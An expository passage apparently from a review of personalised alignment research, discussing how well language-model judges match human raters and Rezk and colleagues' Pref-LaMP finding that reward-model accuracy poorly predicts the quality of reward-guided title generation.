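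Zhang and colleagues call the language-model judges unreliable because even the best correlated at only about 0.37 with the average human rating. But the annotators also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.325. If a fourth annotator had agreed with the others to the same extent, their ratings would have correlated with the three-person average at

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) ≈ 0.44

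The best judges were therefore not much worse than another person. Their inflated scores are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether personalisation helps at all.

### Better reward models, nearly the same answers

Many of the methods in this literature produce a reward model, not a chatbot, and their developers usually report how accurately it predicts preferences. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether higher accuracy leads to better text. They argue that training a separate chatbot for each user is too expensive, and that a service would instead use the reward model to guide a shared chatbot as it writes. At each step, the method considers the chatbot's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

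log π(v | x, text so far) + λ × r(x, text so far + v, u)

Here v is the candidate token, π is the shared chatbot, r is the reward model's score for user u, and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

To measure the results without a judge, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of scientific papers. A user is an author, and the preferred answer to an abstract is the title that the author really gave it. The rejected answer is another author's title for a similar abstract. The guided chatbot writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. These are the results for new users with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot:

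| Method | Accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 of the titles |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Pooled model that averages scores over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Similar examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

Reward model accuracy was a poor guide to which method would write the best titles. The pooled reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the resulting titles scored within 0.01 of each other. Three reward models with about 85% accuracy led to scores ranging from 39 to 46. Showing the chatbot a few similar examples worked better than any reward model, except with the smallest chatbots.

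One reason is that a reward model learns from complete titles but must score unfinished ones when it guides a chatbot. Rezk and colleagues add that one badly chosen token can send the rest of the text in the wrong direction. Another possible reason is that the rejected title in their preference pairs belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right answer by checking which title fits the abstract. That skill helps little when the chatbot already writes titles on the right subject.

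The same feature makes Pref-LaMP a weak test of disagreement between users. Almost any reader would choose the title that fits the abstract, whoever the author was, so there may be little for a personalised reward model to learn. The pooled model's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that authors have similar tastes. The gap between accuracy and output quality is more informative, but it may depend on the task. ROUGE-1 gives no credit for a good title that uses different words from the author's. PRISM-X's researchers trained the chatbot directly, which avoided the problem of guiding it token by token.

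Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with titles the chatbot wrote unaided. The pooled reward model rated the guided titles higher in 99.9% of cases, and their ROUGE-1 score was half a point higher. GenARM, a reward model designed to score text token by token, rated its guided titles higher in 99.8% of cases, even though they shared slightly fewer words with the authors' real titles than the unguided ones did.
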